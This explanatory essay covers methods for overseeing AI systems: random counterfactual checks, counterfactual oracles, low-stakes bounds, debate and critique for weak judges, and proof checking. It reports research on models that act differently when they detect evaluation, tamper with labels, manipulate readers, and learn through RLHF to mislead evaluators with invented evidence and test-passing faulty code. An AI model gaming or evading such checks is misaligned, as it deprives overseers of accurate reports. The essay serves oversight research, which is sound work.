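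A trial like this measures the effect of using a tool, but the tool's predictions could still be wrong about the people whose outcomes are missing. If doctors with a recovery model and doctors without one withdraw support from the same kinds of patients at the same point, the same proportion of patients will wake in both groups. The trial will then find no difference, even if doctors in both groups are withdrawing support from people who would have recovered.

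## Can random checks correct a system while it is in use?

So far the insurer has mostly audited a finished batch. But new claims arrive every day, and the insurer also wants its checks to improve future summaries. Developers usually collect labelled examples, train a system on them and then put it to use. Paul Christiano, who studies how people can keep control of AI systems, describes two weaknesses of this approach in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an essay copied on the website Arbital. The world changes, so the old examples become less relevant. The system may also have learned patterns that hold among the training examples but nowhere else.

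His remedy, counterfactual oversight, works like this:

1. The system produces an output, and in most cases people use it unchecked.
2. Once the output exists, a random draw decides whether anyone will evaluate it. Only a small share is selected, say 2%.
3. People evaluate the selected outputs carefully.
4. The developers train the system on these evaluations.
5. The updated system produces the next outputs, and the cycle continues for as long as the system is in use.

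The word "counterfactual" refers to the outputs that nobody selects. The system learns to produce what the evaluators would have approved if they had looked.

The random draw makes this possible. Let $C = 1$ if the draw selects an output and $C = 0$ if it doesn't, and let $\ell$ measure how bad the output is. If the draw has nothing to do with the output, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid C=1] = \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid C=0]$$

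The left side is the average error among checked outputs, which the insurer can measure and train the system to reduce. The right side is the average error among the outputs that nobody reads. Since the two are equal, the system can't reduce one without reducing the other. If a storm brings in claims that depend on engineers' reports, those claims will appear among the checked claims in the same proportion as among the rest, and the system will start learning from them.

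The equation describes averages, though. If 1 in 5,000 claims is of a particular type, the handlers will see one summary of that type per 250,000 outputs, and the system could keep getting that type wrong for years.

In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano describes a version for systems that must act quickly, such as those that trade assets or operate heavy machinery. Before each decision, the system flips a biased coin that comes up heads perhaps once in 100,000 flips. On heads, it consults a person, whose verdict may arrive long after the decision. Whatever the result of the flip, the system predicts what the person would say and acts on that prediction. One person could oversee thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day, and could spend hours on a single decision.

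The outcome then depends on how well the system predicts people's judgements. Christiano argues that a capable system would rarely need to consult people directly, because it could learn from other evidence. For example, if it has heard someone ask for care with some boxes, it can guess that the person would object to dropping them. A weaker system may have to consult people regularly, and will still make mistakes that a person in the room would have caught.

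### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Random selection can also help with forecasts that change what they predict. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an "oracle", an AI system that can only answer questions. If its developers reward it whenever an answer comes true, it may learn to give answers that make themselves true, or that persuade its users to give it more power.

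Their counterfactual oracle gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Someone asks it about a quantity $F$ that a computer can measure later, such as a company's profit. With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs: the answer $o$ stays hidden, and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. Otherwise people read the answer, and the oracle receives nothing. The reward is

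$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, such as $-(F-o)^2$, under which a forecaster does best on average by giving the true expected value. The oracle's best answer is therefore $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the value to expect if nobody sees the prediction. Manipulating readers can't raise its reward, because it earns nothing when there are readers.

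Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could see a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the public forecast was 6. An oracle scored on its published answers could settle on 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5), a forecast that makes itself true, like the bank's forecast of defaults. The counterfactual oracle learned to answer 6. Its error fell to zero when its answers were erased but not when people saw them, because it was predicting what profits would be if no one saw its answers.

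The design suits questions about what will happen if nobody intervenes. Doctors want to know this about a patient with suspected sepsis, so a prediction that assumes they get no warning is useful. But to train the system, the hospital would have to hide a random share of the warnings, which would delay treatment for some of those patients. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning.

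Armstrong and O'Rourke mention other restrictions. Asking an oracle whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure, so that there is an outcome to score. People also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might then predict what will happen after people read the second one's answer.

### What the random draw leaves open

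Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that an erasure is just an episode randomly selected for training. The system keeps learning while in use, from labels that its own answers haven't influenced. On this view, counterfactual oversight applies the same design to predicting human judgements.

Dai originally claimed that such a system couldn't cheat, as long as a secure program measured the distance between its answer and the label. In the comments on the post, Alex Turner objected that the program runs on a physical computer, which a capable system might tamper with. Christiano replied that gradient descent doesn't push a system towards tampering. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its error.

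This led Dai to a harder problem. A system that aims to give the right answer and one that aims to get a good score behave identically until they have a chance to tamper with the label, so they can't be told apart by their scores before then. Even the first kind might try to change the label to match its answer. Dai concluded that training would have to produce a rather unnatural system, one that acts as if it had no influence on the label even when it does. He added a note to the post saying he had changed his mind.

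The commenters also discussed whether a system might accept a worse score now to get better scores later. Ofer described a training method that would encourage this by scrambling the model after every failure and leaving it unchanged after every success, so that the model that eventually survives is one that arranges its own future successes. He and Dai agreed that gradient descent doesn't work this way. Evan Hubinger thought that gradient descent might still produce far-sighted systems, if those are simpler or easier to find. Christiano answered that most algorithms in use roughly optimise performance within each episode, but that he knew of no mechanical test for this.

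Nobody has settled whether random checks can correct a system while it is in use. Random selection makes the checked outputs representative, but two systems with the same average error on them could have learned very different aims.

### How many errors come first

Even if the training works perfectly, it can only start after someone has found an error. Suppose 7% of the insurer's summaries are wrong, handlers check 2% at random, and they recognise every error they see. Each new summary then has a 0.07 × 0.02 = 0.0014 chance of being an error that they catch. On average, they catch the first one after about 1/0.0014 = 714 summaries. By then the system has made about 0.07 × 714 = 50 errors, including the one they caught.

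The 50 is simply 1 divided by the share checked, so it doesn't depend on how accurate the system is. A better system takes longer to make its 50 errors:

| Share checked | Average errors up to the first one caught | Outputs by then, if 7% are wrong | Outputs by then, if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 71 | 5,000 |
| 2% | 50 | 714 | 50,000 |
| 0.2% | 500 | 7,143 | 500,000 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 1.4 million | 100 million |

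The last row uses the rate from Christiano's biased-coin example, which shows how much his proposal relies on the system predicting people well without consulting them.

How soon the handlers catch an error also depends on luck. At a 2% rate, they have an even chance of catching one of the first 34 or so errors, but about one time in 20 they will miss the first 148. If they overlook four in ten of the errors they read, as in the first section, the first error they catch will on average be the 83rd rather than the 50th. One caught error may not be enough to correct the system, which goes on making mistakes while the handlers collect more examples and the developers retrain it.

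The checks also leave most errors in summaries that have already gone out. If 700 of 10,000 summaries contain errors, handlers who read 200 at random will find about 14 and miss the other 686 or so. If those 14 share a cause, such as a misread form, the insurer can search the old summaries for the same fault. Otherwise, the checks mainly benefit future customers.

### Low stakes and high stakes

This is tolerable for most insurance summaries. A wrong date causes a delay, and the insurer can correct an underpayment when the customer complains. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls such situations low-stakes. He means that a few decisions never matter much, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

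He also gives a formal version. Let $\rho$ be the most that a single decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions the system makes before the developers can retrain it on the latest data, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that does what people want, within

$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

The $O$ means "up to a constant factor". Ignoring that factor, suppose a bad decision costs at most £10 and retraining lags by 100 decisions. Over a million decisions, the limit is £1 million, or £1 per decision. Over 100 million, it is £10 million, or 10p per decision. The average loss shrinks because the system keeps learning while the maximum cost of a mistake stays the same. But if one decision could cost £1 billion, the limit over a million decisions would be £100 million per decision, which is too high to be reassuring.

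Mathematicians can prove a limit of this kind for convex problems, in which small improvements always lead towards the best solution. Neural networks don't have this property, and Christiano argues only informally that something similar should hold for them. The argument also depends on correct evaluations, so it fails if the evaluators can't judge the answers.

Many small decisions can still add up to great harm. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days of tiny steps. If people couldn't understand the individual steps, things could get steadily worse without any single decision looking important.

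Suppose the insurer also uses the system to decide which damaged houses a contractor should demolish. If the system wrongly selects a house, a handler who discovers the mistake a week later can't undo the demolition, and retraining the system doesn't help the owner. Christiano treats handling catastrophes as a separate part of the problem, which he finds harder to define.

One way to handle decisions like these is for the insurer to have people check every demolition before it happens. This takes time, and handlers will still miss some errors. If 7 in 100 recommendations are wrong and handlers miss 4 in 10 of those errors, about 3 of the 7 houses will still be demolished. The insurer also has to know in advance which decisions are irreversible. For example, a summary that seems routine may lead someone to throw away a carpet that was the only evidence for a claim.

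If a single decision could cause an irreversible disaster, the error rate must be known to be low enough before the system is used. A system that makes a million such decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of causing at least one. To keep the total risk below about 1%, the rate must be under 1 in 100 million. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 300 million checks with no errors.

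### When the system can tell who is looking

Randomly checked outputs represent the unchecked ones only if the system can't tell which outputs people will check. If its summaries were 99% accurate when it could foresee a check and 80% accurate otherwise, the handlers would measure 99% accuracy and train the system on unrepresentative outputs. This is a concern because AI systems are already fully aware that people are evaluating them, as Christiano writes in *returning to arc* (2026).

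Counterfactual oversight offers some protection against a system that can recognise when it is being tested. A special test may look different from ordinary work, but the insurer checks real claims and draws them at random after the system has written its summaries, so the system has no sign of which claims will be checked. The insurer can lose this protection through carelessness, for instance if handlers check only claims that arrive on weekdays, or if someone marks the chosen files in advance. Christiano thinks that ordinary precautions are enough for most current systems, and that nobody is likely to need cryptographic random numbers. He includes unpredictability in the design so that it would also work for much more capable systems.

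Random checking does little to prevent a single harmful act, however. If 2% of acts are checked, an act the system performs only once has a 98% chance of going unreviewed, whether or not the system can predict which acts will be checked. In the other 2% of cases, reviewers see the act only after it has happened.

### Estimating rare failures without waiting for one

For high-stakes decisions, it would help to know the probability of a failure that nobody has ever seen. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano directs, is trying to estimate such probabilities from a model's internal structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three together is $10^{-18}$, so someone who relied on random samples would need about $10^{18}$ of them.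 Someone who knew the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, from about 3 million samples, and multiply them. (Everything depends on the independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.)

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did something similar for real but very simple neural networks. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, how the averages, variances and more complicated relationships between the numbers change. It does this without running any input through the network.

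In one test, the method estimated how often a value at the end of the network would exceed a threshold. Its typical error was under 30% for probabilities of around 1 in 570,000, using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. That many samples would usually contain no such event, so estimating the probability from the observed frequency would usually give zero.

These networks had random weights and had not been trained to do anything. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. ARC has launched a public contest to find improvements and acknowledges that even this first step is incomplete.

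Trained networks will be harder. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular complicated relationships important, and the current method would miss them. The researchers hope to record these relationships as they form during training. One ARC researcher writes in an account of the group's agenda that they don't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. They also need a way to handle real-world inputs, such as people's questions to a chatbot, which follow no known formula.

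Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems surpass people so broadly that its researchers' work no longer matters. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

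## How can answers be checked when the auditor could not have produced them?

Random checks help only if the person checking can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which doesn't always require being able to produce the answer. Suppose an AI system is asked for the prime factors of 8,633 and answers 89 and 97. Finding them by hand could mean trying 24 primes, but one multiplication confirms them. For a 600-digit product of two large primes, no publicly known method would find the factors on ordinary computers in a reasonable time, but any laptop can multiply them in an instant.

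This advantage depends on the kind of claim. An answer claiming that something exists can include the thing itself, such as the two factors, for the handler to check. But a claim that a summary leaves out nothing important comes with nothing similar to test, so the handler has to search the whole file for omissions.

### What a proof checker verifies

Mathematicians can make a long argument almost as easy to check as a multiplication. They write the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. The check works the same way whoever wrote the proof, even if no human could have found it.

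The program can't check whether the theorem is the one people had in mind. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 10 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that $n - 10$ is never negative, which is false in ordinary arithmetic whenever $n$ is less than 10. A mathematician would spot this quickly, but a slightly wrong definition in a research problem is much harder to see. For this reason, Lean's public leaderboard for AI-written proofs uses software to verify solutions, but new problems go through a careful review first.

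A formal proof may also differ from the paper that people read. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and supplied a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who studies the paper to learn why the result is true may be reading an argument that no computer has checked.

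A proof checker also can't determine whether a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing papers containing the solutions, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

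### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. This standard was looser than in August, when OpenAI formalised all the proofs it released and, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, accepted responsibility for their correctness. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalised October results could contain problems.

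A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised another 14. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one withdrawn manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credits its own internal audit, whereas a later round-up, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), credits outside experts.

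Three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, but this does not establish an error rate of 0.4%, because there is no sign that anyone has carefully read them all. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

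Some of the manuscripts are hard for anyone to judge. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, and its answer described at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination". That answer is weak evidence, since a model that couldn't have found a proof may be no better than a human reader at judging it.

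Even the results with Lean proofs need some human reading, because someone has to check that the formal statements match the original problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted on 10 October that nobody had done so yet. Comparing two statements usually takes far less time than following a proof, so this seems a sensible place for mathematicians to start.

By late November, nobody appeared to have published a count of the results that outside mathematicians had checked and accepted. Experts could estimate how many results contain fatal errors by checking a random sample. Roughly 216 of the 372 main results have no Lean proof. If experts checked 60 of these, drawn at random, and found no fatal errors, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the 216 contain one, assuming they would notice any fatal error in the papers they checked. So far, mathematicians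 seem to have chosen papers that interest them instead.

OpenAI handled some later results differently. On 26 October it announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how fast any program can solve certain logic puzzles. Two of the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis are examining the result with a colleague, but they stress that their involvement does not certify it, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. The day before the announcement, an independent panel of mathematicians had advised companies not to pick in advance who sees results first, partly because a company then benefits from the reputation of the people it picks. At the end of October, a third result, a 1,147-page proof about the foundations of particle physics, was still available only to five physicists, so no one else could check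 it.

### Helping a judge who can't check alone

Most answers can't be turned into Lean code. An engineer's report may conclude that a storm brought down a wall, and no handler can tell whether the reasoning is sound. Researchers have proposed several ways to help a weaker judge, all of which replace one hard judgement with easier ones.

The simplest method is a critique, in which another model looks for flaws and shows the judge where they are. A handler who can't assess the whole report may still be able to confirm that page 31 records rotten timber a month before the storm. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics also invented some. When a critic finds no flaws, the answer may still contain some, so the result is only as reassuring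 as the critic is good at finding them.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers before a judge. Each model has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to settle the points they dispute. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than a true one.

Debate can fail if a debater builds a long argument with a flaw that nobody can locate. Suppose the argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and the judge has time to examine only one step. An honest debater who knows that the conclusion is wrong, but not which step is false, has a 1 in 100 chance of sending the judge to the right one. Theorists call this the problem of obfuscated arguments and have designed more elaborate debates to reduce it.

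The judge can also break the task into parts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a version called iterated amplification, which combines answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a hard question. The handler might ask separately how strong the wind was, how much force the wall could withstand and whether anyone had reported cracks. But if a conclusion depends on ten answers, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten will be right only about 60% of the time. Someone also has to think of the right subquestions. If the handler doesn't ask about rot, they could receive only correct answers and still wrongly blame the storm.

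### Testing the help on known answers

To test whether these methods work, researchers need questions that they can answer and the judge can't. In a design called sandwiching, non-experts try to match experts' answers with a model's help. Mathematicians tested AI systems directly in a similar way in a challenge called First Proof, using ten research problems that they had already solved. Even then, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether an attempted proof is correct without expert review.

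Debate experiments usually include a comparison called consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer without an opponent. Many experimenters make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time.

The best-known early experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting, and that more persuasive debaters helped them more. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate that year without hiding information from the judges, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues review both results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Part of the early success may have come from debaters quoting passages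 that the judge couldn't otherwise see.

Elasky and colleagues tested judges who could see everything. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy condition, the solver defended its answer. In the debate condition, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. Neither the solver nor the critic had to defend an answer it disagreed with, which makes this a fairer comparison than the usual one. The study measured macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

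| Task | Solver and critic (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points |

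The last two changes could easily be due to chance. The other three are substantial, though a simpler prompt halved the gain for the larger Qwen pair. The Gemini result is the most relevant because the judge could solve only one puzzle in eight but still benefited from the critic. In the three successful pairs, the judges' false-positive rates fell by 7 to 10 points.

Elasky and colleagues trace the difference to two conditions: the critic has to be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge has to test what the critic says. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critics were no better than the judges, and the judges tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough. With only five pairs, it's hard to separate the effects of these conditions from those of the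 models' general ability.

Debate also helped people in Carro and colleagues' experiments, but not by much. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the safety of "mirror life". Participants chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single consultant.

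With two options, guessing gives 50%. The debate percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) after. With that many people, the 95% interval around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 67%, so the judges may have ended up little better than guessers. Part of the gain may also have come from their unusually low starting point. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

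Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. When similar judges discussed a case, judges in the minority abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, even though those with right answers were more confident.

### When approval becomes the goal

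Developers use a judge's scores to train models as well as to assess finished answers, which creates a further problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. If people can't spot certain errors, the first model can score better by making its errors harder to spot. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better.

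Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then 35 people judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 computing and engineering students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators didn't know whether a model had produced an output before or after the training.

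After the models were trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs, though the outputs were hardly more accurate. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators' false-positive rate rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose by 18 points. The trained models invented supporting evidence and wrote faulty programs that still passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

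A later replication casts doubt on what caused this. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll noticed that their retrained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage, so it could hardly reward correct answers.

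When they restored the full passages and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, so the choice of model may have mattered too. They repeated only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate evaluators who have no time to read it.

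The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, and the replication doesn't change that. But a model that can't see the passage has little chance of learning to answer correctly, so the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary training. It is better evidence about the extreme case where neither the model nor the source of its reward can check the answer, and training can therefore reward only how convincing an answer sounds.

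Newer evidence on ordinary training is also inconclusive. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. When the prompt asked for citations, the share of outputs with at least one invented citation fell from 9% to under 1% for the raw models but rose from 34% to 74% for the post-trained ones. The study didn't vary the reward, so it can't show that training on approval was responsible. Asking for citations also produces more of them, which gives each output more chances to contain an invented one.

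Debate may make this kind of training safer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They had an answer key but used it only to measure the results. When the judge saw only the solution, the rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

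That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key. The stability matters more than the small two-point gain, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

The benefit depended on limiting how much the critic could write. Without a limit, the critic won nearly every time by writing more, because the judge favoured longer arguments. A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues also raised accuracy, but the critic learned to win with false objections. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

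### From known answers to unknown ones

Researchers could score all these experiments only because they knew the right answers, and help that works on questions with known answers may not work on questions nobody can answer.

Questions with known answers are not a random sample of the ones people need help with. A wrong program usually fails on some input, which a critic can name and a judge can try, but a wrong theory about why a wall collapsed may have no flaw that is as easy to demonstrate. Weighting can't correct for this, just as it couldn't correct for claims in a language that no handler reads. Elasky and colleagues therefore call it an untested hypothesis that their findings extend beyond tasks a computer can check.

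Supervised systems will also become more capable. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who measured how well weaker models could supervise stronger ones in four games. Debate worked best for a given difference in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised model grew stronger.

The objection is weaker when an expert can find the answer but the auditor can't. The insurer could pay an engineer to assess 100 randomly chosen summaries that rely on technical reports. Some handlers would judge the same summaries with a critic's help and others without it, and the insurer could see which group accepted fewer bad ones. Because the test cases come from the insurer's own work, the result applies to the rest of those summaries.

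When no expert knows the answer, researchers can try to extend their trust in small steps. They test a method on easy questions, use it to establish answers to slightly harder ones, and test the next version against those answers. They can rehearse this on questions with known answers by hiding the answers to all but the easiest and seeing how hard the questions can get before the method fails. Kenton and colleagues found some encouraging evidence when they weakened their judge further and an extra round of debate made up for it. But the approach depends on no step being much larger than the ones before, and on mistakes not building up from step to step, as they can when a judge breaks a task into parts.

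Some answers can be checked by waiting for the outcome. Researchers could have judges assess a set of forecasts or engineering designs with a critic's help, record the verdicts, and score those verdicts once the outcomes are known. This assumes that the outcome arrives while the method is still in use, and that acting on the verdict doesn't change the outcome. It also assumes that questions that are eventually answered resemble those that never are.

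Independent replication can check an answer without waiting for an outcome. Wen and colleagues' paper passed peer review at a major conference, and other researchers cited it as a natural example of misleading behaviour. A second group found the shortened passages by rerunning the code, and each corrected run took about three days on eight expensive processors. In mathematics, plby's *Erdos90* provides a Lean proof of an OpenAI model's counterexample to a conjecture about distances between points, so readers can rerun the check themselves.

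Agreement between two groups is weak evidence that they are right if both rely on the same faulty data. The same is true of agreement between AI models that share errors. Researchers need questions with known answers to measure how often two methods fail together, and they have to assume that the methods are equally independent on questions whose answers are unknown.
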